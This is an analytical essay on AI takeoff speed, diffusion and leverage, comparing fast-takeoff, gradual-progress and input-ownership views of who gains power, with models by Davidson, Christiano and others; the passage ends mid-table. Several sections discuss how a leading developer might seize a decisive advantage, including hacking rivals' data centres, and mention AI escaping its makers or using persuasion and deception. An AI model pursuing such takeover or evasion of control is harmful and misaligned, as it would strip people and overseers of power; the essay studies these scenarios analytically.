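# How AI Takeoff Speed and Diffusion Decide Who Gains Early Power

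## What takeoff, diffusion and leverage mean

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Researchers disagree about how long it would last and whether it would happen inside one company or across many companies and countries. Both affect who gains power, because an organisation that has a useful ability before its rivals can turn it into money or influence until they catch up, and the faster AI improves, the more a few months' head start may be worth.

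Some of the disagreement comes from loose vocabulary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US research organisation RAND, gives the example of a computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. Both may be right, because the computer scientist is forecasting when a system will exist and the economist is forecasting when it will change the economy.

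### Transformative AI and takeoff

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The term comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, where Karnofsky (2016) defined it by its effects in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*. A system can therefore qualify without thinking like a person or matching people at everything. The definition still requires a very large change, and Muehlhauser (2019) reported in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it. Forecasters often use a measurable version, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth.

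Takeoff speed is how long the takeoff lasts, and it has two common definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. He calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months to years, and slow if it lasts decades to centuries. The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses economic growth, and calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within a single year. Even that would be fast by recent standards, since countries have recently taken about 30 years to double their output.

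Bostrom's definition concerns capability takeoff, which is how fast the best AI systems improve. Christiano's concerns impact takeoff, which is how fast AI changes the economy and the world. Suppose a developer's AI goes from matching the company's own engineers to far surpassing them in six months, and the company keeps the system for internal use. Capability takeoff has been fast, but impact takeoff has been slow because hospitals, building firms and ministries carry on much as before. Sarma and colleagues note that some people find this combination especially worrying, because outsiders could see very little of it. The reverse is also possible. If AI improved only modestly each year but firms adopted every improvement immediately, the economy would still change a great deal.

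History gives some reason to expect a delay between the two. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads more easily, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. But signing up for a chatbot is a much smaller step than rebuilding a factory around a new power source, so neither case settles how long the delay would be for advanced AI.

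A gradual takeoff can also be short. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander compares it to Mount Everest, whose slope is continuous but too steep to ski. He is discussing a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI improves without a sudden jump, yet goes from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. Significantly superhuman systems follow within another year.

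### Two kinds of diffusion

Diffusion can mean the spread of two different things. One is the capability itself, which spreads when other developers learn to build what the leader has built. *Keeping up with the GPTs*, by the research group Epoch AI, gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

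The computing power needed to train a model to a given level of capability also falls every year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that it halves about every two months. This alone does not bring a follower to the frontier (the most capable systems in existence at the time, released or not), because the leader also needs less computing power for the same result and uses what it saves to train something better. A small firm may therefore reach last year's standard for very little money and still be as far behind as before.

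Use of AI also spreads, as firms, people and countries put AI to work without being able to build it. When a technology first arrives is a poor guide to how much people use it. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) draws on historical data for 139 countries and reports that the internet reached poor countries only about six years after rich ones, while the gap in how intensively countries use new technologies has been widening.

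The difference matters for power because AI developers face new rivals when capability spreads but mostly gain customers when use spreads. A country whose offices all run on a foreign company's AI may be much richer for it, but it also depends on that company.

### Who develops AI, who provides it and who controls it

The AI researcher Richard Ngo has suggested worrying less about fast and slow takeoff and more about where takeoff happens, on a range from "concentrated" (one organisation in one country) to "distributed" (many organisations and countries). Barnett (2024), in *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, agreed that this matters but objected that "concentrated" can mean three things:

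- Development is concentrated if a few organisations build most of the leading models. Shares of computing power, revenue or research breakthroughs would show it.
- Provision is concentrated if a few organisations run the models as a service. A single developer could license its model to hundreds of independent hosts, in which case development would be concentrated and provision would not.
- Control is concentrated if a few people decide what AI systems actually do. At one extreme every major system obeys the US president, and at the other billions of users each set their own tasks.

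In 2024, Barnett thought that AI development was becoming concentrated, that provision probably was too, and that control remained widely spread among users. Two people who disagree about whether AI is centralised could therefore both be right.

A reader of Barnett's post replied that development, provision and control form a chain of dependency, so whoever holds the models or the hardware can cut everyone else off. The reader expected them to do so during a takeoff. Barnett answered that Amazon has the final say over the servers it rents out, but it depends on its customers' payments and could not use all those servers itself, so in practice it lets customers run what they like. Law can further protect this freedom, as it does for money in a bank account. He conceded that people might misjudge who is in control, and that a government able to nationalise AI may have held control all along.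 He thought this would be a mistake about the facts and no reason to stop distinguishing control from development and provision.

This argument succeeds as a defence of the three categories but is weaker as a forecast, because Amazon's restraint depends on its servers being worth more to customers than to Amazon. A developer whose AI could speed up its own research might find its chips worth more to itself than to customers, and would then have good reason to keep them. Unless courts still enforced contracts, users' control would be least secure in the circumstances the reader had in mind.

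### From a lead in months to a ratio

A lead is how far one actor is ahead of another, measured either as the number of months the follower needs to reach the leader's current capability or as the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's. The two measures can move in opposite directions, and people arguing about takeoff often go wrong by switching between them.

The ratio usually compares effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If a new training method halves the computing power needed for a given result, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute.

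Tenfold growth a year is a convenient and fairly cautious figure for this quantity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in the computing power behind the largest training runs at about fivefold a year, and improvement in algorithms at roughly two- to sixfold. Together these multiply to 10- to 30-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, also gives fivefold growth in training compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year for software, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 50, which would bring the total to about fiftyfold.

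If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year and the follower is L months behind, the leader has g^(L/12) times as much effective compute as the follower. With tenfold annual growth and a four-month lead, that is the cube root of 10, or about 2.2. If progress becomes three times as fast, a year brings three tenfold increases, or a factor of 1,000. The leader's advantage then depends on whether the follower stays four months behind.

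| Growth in effective compute | Lead in months | Leader's advantage as a ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold a year | 4 | 2.2 |
| 1,000-fold a year, catching up takes as long as before | 4 | 10 |
| 1,000-fold a year, catching up is also three times as fast | 1.3 | 2.2 |

A full year of progress used to produce a ratio of 10. A follower that stays four months behind through the speed-up is therefore at the same disadvantage as one that was a year behind at the old pace. If catching up speeds up by the same factor, the follower's position relative to the leader does not change.

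Which of these happens depends on how followers catch up. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagined two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. The gap in time also stays the same between developers who rely entirely on their own discoveries. But if 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from public sources, those ideas speed up both developers. The follower then has only the leader's few secret ideas to make up and is moving much faster, so the gap in time shrinks sharply.

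Copying might not keep pace, however. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argued that leaks and spying would stop once AI systems did the research, because no human employees would know the secrets. AI might equally make the secrets easier to steal, and so far both claims are guesses.

The arithmetic above assumes that growth, once it has sped up, settles at a steady rate. If AI contributes more and more to its own improvement, the growth rate may itself keep rising. Davidson works through this case for national economies in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Under ordinary exponential growth, an economy eight times the size of another remains eight times the size if both grow at the same rate. For faster-than-exponential growth he uses the hyperbolic formula

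Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time and k is a constant that sets the pace. The bottom of the fraction reaches zero at a time T = 1/(kY₀), and output shoots upwards as that moment approaches. A follower four months behind traces the same curve with T four months later. Dividing the leader's output by the follower's gives

ratio = 1 + 4 / (months left until the leader's T)

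With a constant four-month lead, the leader is about 1.2 times as large as the follower two years before T, twice as large four months before, and five times as large one month before. Nothing real grows without limit, so the formula can only describe growth before some constraint takes hold. Davidson also thinks that followers could well keep the gap from widening by copying the leader, unless the leader made a large, coordinated effort to stop the copying.

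A delay in adopting AI has a similar effect. Coefficient Giving compares the frontier economies to a cyclist who reaches a descent 30 seconds before the next rider and pulls further ahead even if both pedal equally hard. In its central scenario, poorer countries adopt AI in production ten years late, and after 25 years their average income is about a fifth of what it would have been with immediate adoption.

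### Leverage, the actors and the four views

Leverage is an actor's power to shape outcomes against the wishes of others because it has AI capability, or inputs to AI, that they lack. It differs from a lead, since a developer with the best model has little leverage if customers can switch to one nearly as good. A chip supplier with no model of its own may have a great deal. The power gained from a tenfold advantage in effective compute depends on what the extra capability can do and what others can do to resist it, so it need not be tenfold. The extreme case is what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world.

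The actors who might gain leverage are AI companies, small groups inside them, states, the owners of chips and industry, and the firms and people who adopt the technology. These categories overlap, since Google, for example, both trains models and owns data centres, but the leading developers are far from owning everything they need. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half.

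Four views compete over which of these actors would gain power first and keep it:

- A fast takeoff favours whoever starts it, because the first developer to automate AI research would improve its systems faster than anyone else could follow.
- Gradual progress spreads power widely, because rivals copy each advance and users adopt it before the leader can get far ahead.
- A gradual takeoff can still produce a dominant leader, because, as *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a summary of a RAND model, sets out, data from wide use and income reinvested in chips can make a lead feed on itself.
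- Power goes to the owners of scarce inputs, because once many developers can build capable AI, the advantage lies with those who hold the chips, energy and factories that everyone needs to use it.

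## The view that a fast takeoff favours whoever starts it

The mathematician I. J. Good reasoned in 1965 that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine better than people at all such work could "design even better machines". Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) extended Good's argument about speed to the question of power. If a takeoff lasted only hours, days or weeks, Bostrom argued, the first project would almost certainly finish before a second one began. It would then hold a decisive strategic advantage, which it could use to set up what he called a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top who can block any threat to its supremacy. The *Takeoff speeds report*, the long version of a 2023 model described below, similarly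 argues that a faster takeoff leaves less time for progress to spread, so fewer actors matter and one of them is more likely to gain such an advantage.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that once self-improvement passed a critical point, it would reach superintelligence in "weeks or less". *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026), which criticises the view, treats Good, Bostrom and Yudkowsky as the view's canonical sources. Some current defenders put more weight on months than on weeks. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the position the "dominance doctrine" and collects statements of it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks "a lead of mere months could be decisive" in a rapid intelligence explosion, because it could be the difference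 between roughly human-level AI and far better AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that a temporary lead could become a durable one. In a pitch to investors reported by TechCrunch, Anthropic predicted that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch.

People can accept the argument without wanting anyone to win. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover "by whoever controls superintelligence" among the dangers the world should prepare for. Some who take the argument seriously also expect it to become relevant soon. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. He counts coding as fully automated once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for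 their work.

### The five premises

The argument needs five things to be true:

1. AI automates AI research before most other work. This depends on how much of the research people do at a computer, and on how quickly they can check the results. Developers must also choose to spend computing power on research that they could have sold to customers.
2. Automated research speeds itself up. Each round of improvement has to add more research capacity than the next round uses up (r above 1, in the notation researchers use), and shortages of chips or data must not cancel the gain.
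3. The leader crosses the threshold first. Its lead has to survive until then, and it needs enough chips to run a great many AI researchers. A rival with a slightly worse model and far more computing power might get there sooner, and a thief who copied the model would erase the lead at once.
4. The leader's gap then grows faster than rivals can copy. This depends on secrecy, on rivals having no large advantage in chips, and on the acceleration lasting.
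5. A large enough gap gives a decisive strategic advantage. The leader must be able to turn better AI into force or bargaining power before others react. It must also keep its own AI under control, which is where people who expect superintelligence to escape its makers part company with this view.

Defenders of this view often claim that once AI does the research, any gap between the leader and the rest "could only grow over time", as Amadori and colleagues describe the doctrine, and at an increasing pace. This is correct for the ratio of capability if progress keeps accelerating and the follower retraces the leader's path at a fixed delay, but it doesn't hold in general. Suppose the leader slows down as it nears the limit of what better software can extract from its chips. A follower three months behind on the same path will keep advancing and end up almost level. A fast takeoff could still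 favour the leader, which only needs the gap to stay wide for long enough to do something decisive. But defenders then have to specify how long that is, which depends on what the leader intends to do.

Defenders of this view cite superhuman hacking, drone swarms, new weapons of mass destruction, and missile defences good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence. Aschenbrenner thinks the advantage would hold even against a nuclear power, partly because robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. He writes that older militaries would be outclassed "within a matter of years". An actor with a lead of a few months would have to keep or widen that lead while building the factories. Hacking is the most obvious way to avoid this delay because it needs no factories.

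The leader might not have to fight. Aschenbrenner imagines the United States offering China and other rivals non-interference and a share of the benefits once it is clear who will win, in return for rules against spreading the technology. This is still leverage in the sense used here, since the others would accept only because they had no better option.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) gave the first detailed numbers for this view. It built on a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who had estimated when developers could afford enough computing power to train human-level AI. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson's main addition was the effect of AI taking over AI research on the way to human-level AI.

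The model produced the forecast, mentioned earlier, of about three years from 20 per cent automation to full automation. These percentages cover cognitive tasks, each weighted by what people earned from it in 2020. AI counts as able to automate a task if the switch would be profitable, firms could reorganise for it within a year, and there is enough computing power to replace everyone doing the task. World output was about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it paid for labour, so the 20 per cent starting point is large, at about $10 trillion of labour a year. The forecast describes a capability takeoff, because the model estimates what AI could do if firms made the effort.

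It then estimates the distance between the two points, meaning how many times as much effective compute the second system takes to train as the first. Davidson's best guess was 10,000, but he considered anything from 10 to 100 million plausible. He acknowledged that the evidence was thin. OpenAI's GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more jumps of that size might cover the distance, which gives about 90,000. He also got a much smaller estimate of around 100 by "extrapolating heroically" from human brains, where a 10 per cent increase in size goes with about five extra IQ points.

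Next comes speed. The effective compute in the largest training run is a product of three things:

effective compute = software efficiency × computing power per dollar × dollars spent

Their growth rates therefore add. Davidson expected effective compute to grow about threefold a year with human effort alone, which would cover the distance in eight years. A fuller version of the calculation, with more bottlenecks, gave 12 years.

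AI then starts to help with research. If it takes over a share x of the tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, and output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x). The gain is larger if AI also does much more work on its tasks than people did. He put the upper limit at 1/(1 − x)³, based on his best guess about how much the remaining human tasks would slow everything down. Automating a fifth of research tasks would multiply output by between 1.25 and 2, automating half by between 2 and 8, and automating three-quarters by between 4 and 64. The extra research raises effective compute, which lets AI take over more tasks and speed up research again. This loop cut the 12 years to about five.

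Finally, he ran the model many times with inputs drawn from the ranges he thought plausible. The median fell to about three years, partly because some runs had short distances and others had AI research automated well before the rest of the economy. He then used his judgement to adjust the results for sudden jumps that the model cannot represent and for delays in training and deployment.

| Probability that takeoff is over | Simulation | Davidson's own estimate |
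|---|---|---|
| 10% | within 0.8 years | within 0.3 years |
| 20% | within 1.2 years | within 0.8 years |
| 50% | within 2.9 years | within 3 years |
| 80% | within 7.6 years | within 10 years |
| 90% | within 12.5 years | within 20 years |

He expected superintelligence to follow human-level AI within a year, because human-level AI would multiply the effort going into software research more than tenfold when software efficiency was already doubling roughly every year.

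These numbers date from mid-2023, when Davidson believed that AI could readily automate less than 1 per cent of tasks and the model's median date for human-level AI was 2043. Inputs have grown much faster than he assumed. At the 10- to 30-fold annual growth in effective compute described earlier, a 10,000-fold gap takes four years to cross at the slower rate and under three at the faster, even without help from AI.

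His own thinking has also changed, and his later work for the research group Forethought concentrates on a software intelligence explosion, in which better AI software speeds up research without more or better chips. The 2023 model also left out data, treating only software and computing power as inputs to AI development. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026), he concludes that data shortages would slow the early stages of an explosion but not stop it from accelerating.

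The model supports only part of the argument about power. It tracks the world's largest training run and includes no rivals, so it can help show whether research speeds itself up, but not whether a follower can keep pace. It also cannot predict when AI will become superhuman at persuasion or deception, either of which might matter more for seizing power than the share of office work AI can do. Sarma and colleagues want influential models of this kind to get the same adversarial scrutiny as climate models, with regular comparisons of predictions and outcomes.

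### A six-month lead and a two-week lead

Whether a head start is decisive depends on how long it is relative to the takeoff, the time AI takes to go from automating AI research to superintelligence. Suppose one leader is six months ahead of its nearest rival and another is two weeks ahead. If takeoff lasts a year, the six-month leader reaches superintelligence when its rival is halfway through takeoff. If it lasts three months, that leader finishes three months before its rival starts. In both cases, the two-week leader's rival reaches superintelligence only two weeks later. The two-week leader finishes before its rival starts only if takeoff lasts less than two weeks, as Yudkowsky thought possible.

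The same comparison can be made with ratios. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, which separates feedback through software, chip design and chip production, estimates that effective training compute has recently doubled about every three months. It puts the theoretical maximum at about 100 times that pace, or about one doubling a day. If each follower stays the same number of days behind, the leaders' advantages are as follows.

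| Pace of progress | Time to double | Two-week lead | Six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent | 3 months | 1.1-fold | 4-fold |
| 3 times recent | 1 month | 1.4-fold | 64-fold |
| 10 times recent | 9 days | 2.9-fold | about 1 million-fold |
| 100 times recent | 1 day | about 16,000-fold | beyond any plausible limit |

Davidson's 10,000-fold distance between AI that can do a fifth of cognitive work and AI that can do all of it helps show what these ratios might mean. Even if the pace only triples, a six-month leader's 64-fold advantage covers a little under half of that distance, counted in doublings. At ten times the pace, the leader is ahead by more than the whole distance, provided that the faster progress lasts for six months before reaching some limit.

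The two-week leader does much worse. Even at ten times the recent pace, its 2.9-fold advantage covers only about an eighth of the distance, and it needs a pace close to the theoretical maximum to cover all of it. This result depends heavily on the true distance, which nobody knows. If the distance were only tenfold, the bottom of Davidson's range, the same advantage would cover nearly half of it.

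A two-week lead also leaves very little time to act. The leader could not build a drone fleet or a missile shield before its rival had similar AI, so almost its only option would be to stop the rival directly, probably by hacking its data centres or persuading a government to close them. Amadori and colleagues note that a decisive advantage could be used to halt every other AI programme by force, which would make the lead permanent. To attempt this, the two-week leader would have to trust an AI it had barely had time to test. The six-month leader has more options, but someone might steal its model during those six months.

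So the view is fairly convincing for a leader with a long head start, even if takeoff lasts many months. For a leader who is just slightly ahead, it holds only if takeoff is extremely fast, the distance to cover is short, or the leader can stop its rival at once.

### Where experiments are slow

A long-standing objection is that greater intelligence helps little when progress depends on slow experiments. A biologist who is twice as clever still has to wait for cells to grow. Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, argues that Archimedes was probably as able as Einstein but could not have discovered relativity without the observations and mathematics of the intervening two thousand years. Similarly, physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but could not confirm it until 2012.

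Luuk tested the idea with a simulation published in November 2026. A simulated researcher chooses ideas from a pool and tests them, and each success opens up further ideas. Intelligence is the probability β that the researcher picks the best idea available instead of one at random. A test takes the same time however intelligent the researcher is. If a share p of the ideas in the pool would work, the chance of picking a useful one is

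β + (1 − β)p

The simulation gives an ordinary researcher a β of 0.1 and a superintelligent one 0.9. The superintelligence is only about 1.7 times as fast when half the ideas would work, because even a random choice often works, but about 8.3 times as fast when one idea in a hundred would. With these values, the advantage cannot exceed 0.9/0.1, or ninefold.

In the simulation's easiest scenario, most of the necessary knowledge was already available and the pool contained no deliberate dead ends. The superintelligence finished only 1.8 times as fast as the ordinary researcher there, because the ordinary researcher wasted little time. Slow experiments were not the cause, since tests in that scenario were quick. In the scenario with slow physical tests, the superintelligence was 8.9 times as fast.

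Slow testing instead lengthens the total time. Even a researcher who always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time in the physical scenario and 9.4 in the digital one. If the digital work took nine days, the physical work would take almost two and a half years. The better form of the objection is that a superintelligence could be far ahead of human scientists in a field and still need years to finish.

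The ninefold ceiling is weaker evidence, because it follows from the two values of β that Luuk chose. The assumption that each test takes a fixed time matters more. It would fail if an AI found quicker ways to test ideas or ran automated laboratories around the clock, and the simulation cannot show how much time that would save. The paper also says that the model does not represent competitive races, so it does not directly show how far a leader would get ahead of a rival.

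Defenders of the fast-takeoff view reply that AI research is mostly digital. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson acknowledged that someone has to stack the chips in the data centre, but said that most of the work of advancing AI is "stuff that you can do on your laptop". Luuk largely concedes the point, accepting that trial and error can be fast where a computer can run the tests. The simulation is therefore more relevant to what the leader does with its AI afterwards than to whether the AI can improve itself.

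Digital experiments still need chips, however. Testing a new training method may tie up thousands of them for weeks, and a million AI researchers sharing a fixed supply might spend most of their time waiting. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, Davidson called this one of the strongest objections. He did not find it convincing, though he claimed only a good chance of being right.

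Data raises a similar difficulty, because AI can practise some skills much faster than others. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* points out that an AI can play a simulated game billions of times, and that AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours this way. Nobody can practise running a hospital or negotiating a treaty a billion times. Optimists answer that people learn such skills from very few examples, which shows that better learning methods exist. They add that automated researchers could find these methods.

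Today's models were trained on text about the techniques used to build them, but no such text would exist for a technique that an AI had just invented. Forethought calls this a "paradigm tax", and Davidson argues that it would slow every advance without changing whether each one comes faster than the last. If the tax doubles the time each advance takes, three successive advances that would have taken 12, six and three months take 24, 12 and six, so progress still accelerates. The argument holds only if the tax stays roughly constant. If each new technique were much harder to learn than the last, so that the tax multiplied the three durations by two, four and eight, each advance would take 24 months and progress would not accelerate.

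If the reply succeeds, AI research could accelerate rapidly inside a data centre while everything outside it changed much more slowly. Davidson's own model allows for this, since his "wild guess" was that unlimited human-level AI with no additional machinery or buildings would raise world output only about sixfold. With its extraordinary software, a leader could act quickly wherever a computer was enough, although safeguards would reduce its advantage even there. When Luuk added points at which the digital researcher had to wait for outside authorisation, the superintelligent researcher's advantage over the ordinary one dropped from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold. The leader would still depend on ordinary factories for anything that had to be built, and a rival two weeks behind would have the same AI long before the first new factory opened.

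## The view that gradual progress spreads power widely

A developer with a two-week lead is in a weak position because a competitor will soon have an equally capable system. People who expect gradual progress think most leaders will usually have a lead that short. A system strong enough to overpower the world of 2018 would then appear in a world with many other systems almost as strong.

Four arguments support this view. Paul Christiano's is directly about whether one actor could overpower the rest. The other three are about how economies absorb new technology, so each needs a further step to support a conclusion about power.

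### Weaker AI comes before stronger AI

Christiano made his case in *Takeoff speeds*, a 2018 essay that Yudkowsky (2021) answered passage by passage. Its premise is that a worse version of something is easier to build. A slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would also be nearly as valuable, so Christiano expects somebody to build and use it before the more powerful one.

He supports this with an argument about investors. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier another company could have raised half as much, trained an AI that would "merely radically transform the world", and collected enormous profits in the meantime. A rival could also have spent less, sooner, on an AI with a large military advantage and used it against the future leader before the leader finished.

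This reasoning underlies Christiano's test, in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with roughly 3 per cent today and 100 per cent in a one-year doubling. If growth passes through the middle of that range, there will be a period when AI is already transforming the world but nobody yet has its strongest form. Christiano expected this period to last years, not months or decades. The research group AI Impacts found that every doubling of world output since about 3000 BC followed one that took four times as long, though estimates of ancient output are very rough.

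The argument assumes that AI's usefulness rises fairly smoothly with effort, and that developers are already spending so heavily that nobody can leap ahead just by spending more. The conclusion about power also requires that many different actors control the weaker systems. Christiano's test does not check this, since world output could double in four years even if every firm rented its AI from the same company.

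Yudkowsky rejected the assumption that progress will be smooth. Chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the brain machinery that humans have, he wrote, but nowhere near 10 per cent of the impact on the world. Christiano had already replied to this comparison in his essay, arguing that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers select for it at every step. Yudkowsky answered that human evolution still shows that a small change in design can open up a huge range of abilities, whatever was being selected for.

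His other comparison was with a nuclear pile. If each generation of neutrons produces 0.999 times as many in the next, the reaction dies out, and if it produces 1.001 times as many, the reaction grows. After 10,000 generations, the number of neutrons has fallen by a factor of about 22,000 in the first case and risen by about the same factor in the second. A tiny improvement in an AI's ability to improve itself could matter just as much.

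Christiano answered that human researchers are already improving AI at a measurable pace. In his view, AI overtakes them when it contributes about as much as they do, well before it can improve itself in seconds. Once AI has doubled the speed of the whole field, doubling it again might take six months, then three months, and so on. His one exception was that takeoff would be abrupt if people were unable or unwilling to use AI in research and then suddenly changed their minds.

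This answers the nuclear pile example well, but the series he describes is very fast. Intervals of six months, three months, one and a half months and so on, halving each time, add up to only 12 months. AI could pass through every intermediate stage and still leave a follower very little time to use any of them.

Christiano later proposed using revenue as evidence about takeoff speed. Suppose believers in a fast takeoff expect growth to explode when AI revenue is somewhere between $10 million and $10 trillion a year, with each tenfold step equally likely. If revenue passes $1 billion without an explosion, two of the six steps are ruled out, and the odds of a slow takeoff should rise by a factor of 1.5. By $100 billion, they should have risen by a factor of three in total. A critic replied that a theory of fast takeoff need not predict anything about earlier products, just as the conservation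 of energy does not predict how quickly a radioactive atom decays. Rising revenue is evidence against the claim that weaker AI would be commercially trivial, but not against the claim that a different kind of AI will arrive later. Christiano himself still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance at the time of Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

### Adoption sets the pace

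Yudkowsky had another reason to doubt that output would double over four years. Regulators and habit would hold weaker AI back, he thought, so the economy would look normal until one system became able to ignore such obstacles. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor start from the same obstacles and reach the opposite conclusion, because they do not expect any system to escape them. Their essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), separates four stages:

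- Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models.
- Innovation is the development of products that use those methods.
- Adoption is a decision by a person, team or firm to use a product.
- Diffusion is the wider process by which adoption grows, and it may require new laws, customs and company structures. (This is the spread of use, not of capability.)

Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden advance in methods need not cause a sudden change in the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest effects to take decades.

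One of their examples is a tool that the medical software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting patients whose doctors already suspected the illness. Errors like this are hard to find in advance, so hospitals have good reason to adopt such tools slowly.

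Self-driving cars improved through a loop similar to AlphaZero's practice games, in which better software allowed more driving and more driving provided better data. The process took over two decades because companies could not safely put thousands of cars that drove badly on the road. Electricity was delayed because factory owners had to rebuild their factories around production lines and change how they hired and trained workers.

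Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's environment and argue that people get it mostly from their tools. They doubt that AI will be much more capable than people using AI, except in a few areas such as chess. If they are right, the owner of the best model has only a modest advantage over a rival with a slightly worse model and plenty of skilled staff.

They do not claim that the outcome will be equal. A normal technology can still make a society more unequal, and they consider concentrated power dangerous enough to recommend policies against it. Their argument implies only that there would be time for those policies to work. This requires that the main delays come from institutions and habits, so that a better model cannot remove them, and that every important actor faces those delays.

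*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project's reply, disputes both conditions. Hospitals and courts are unusually careful, but it argues that the most aggressive users will set the pace, and that the users who matter most are AI developers, governments and armed forces. A developer needs no regulator's permission to let its AI write code, and its staff are better than anyone at using the technology. If this work produced superintelligence, the developer could use it to get around obstacles elsewhere, for instance by persuading officials to reduce bureaucracy.

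The most damaging objection to the argument as a claim about power is that one developer or one army could be enough to upset the balance between actors, even though average adoption may determine how fast an economy grows. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay leaves a gap here because it excludes military AI, on the grounds that the capabilities are classified and the dynamics unusual.

Narayanan and Kapoor responded in September 2025 in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They wrote that AI that improves its own design will not become superintelligent, because the obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems lie outside that design. In a note, they conceded that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if such self-improvement happens. Reed (2026) takes a similar position in the essay *The Goodhart Singularity*. Reed accepts that AI systems "are starting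 to build themselves" but argues that automating research is not enough for superintelligence in every field.

The two camps' joint article in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (November 2025), shows that neither expects a discontinuous jump in progress. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect continuous progress that speeds up sharply once AI automates AI research, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect steady annual gains like those from earlier technologies. Evidence that progress has been continuous so far therefore does little to settle their disagreement.

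The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) argues that slow adoption limits AI's effect on jobs but does not limit attackers, who can use a new capability without reorganising a company. It also argues that the AI available to the public is at most a few months behind the frontier, so governments should strengthen the defences of hospitals, schools and power grids instead of trying to keep the technology secret. If this is right, no developer would keep a monopoly for long, but the power to do damage would spread fastest.

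### Most of the value is in ordinary work

An AI developer whose customers are slow to adopt its AI can use it for its own research instead. Whether it does depends partly on how much the AI could earn elsewhere. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that automating ordinary work will be worth more than automating research and development at every stage.

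Erdil and Barnett begin with growth accounting, which divides past growth among its causes. Output per hour worked in the United States grew by about 1.9 per cent a year between 1988 and 2022. About 0.8 percentage points of this came from growth in total factor productivity, the part that extra equipment and a better-trained workforce do not explain. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes a quarter of that part to private R&D, and Erdil and Barnett attribute another quarter to public R&D, based on an academic estimate.

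| Source of growth | Percentage points a year | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Private R&D | 0.2 | about 10% |
| Public R&D | 0.2 | about 10% |
| Other productivity gains, such as better management | 0.4 | about 20% |
| More equipment and buildings per worker | about 1 | about half |

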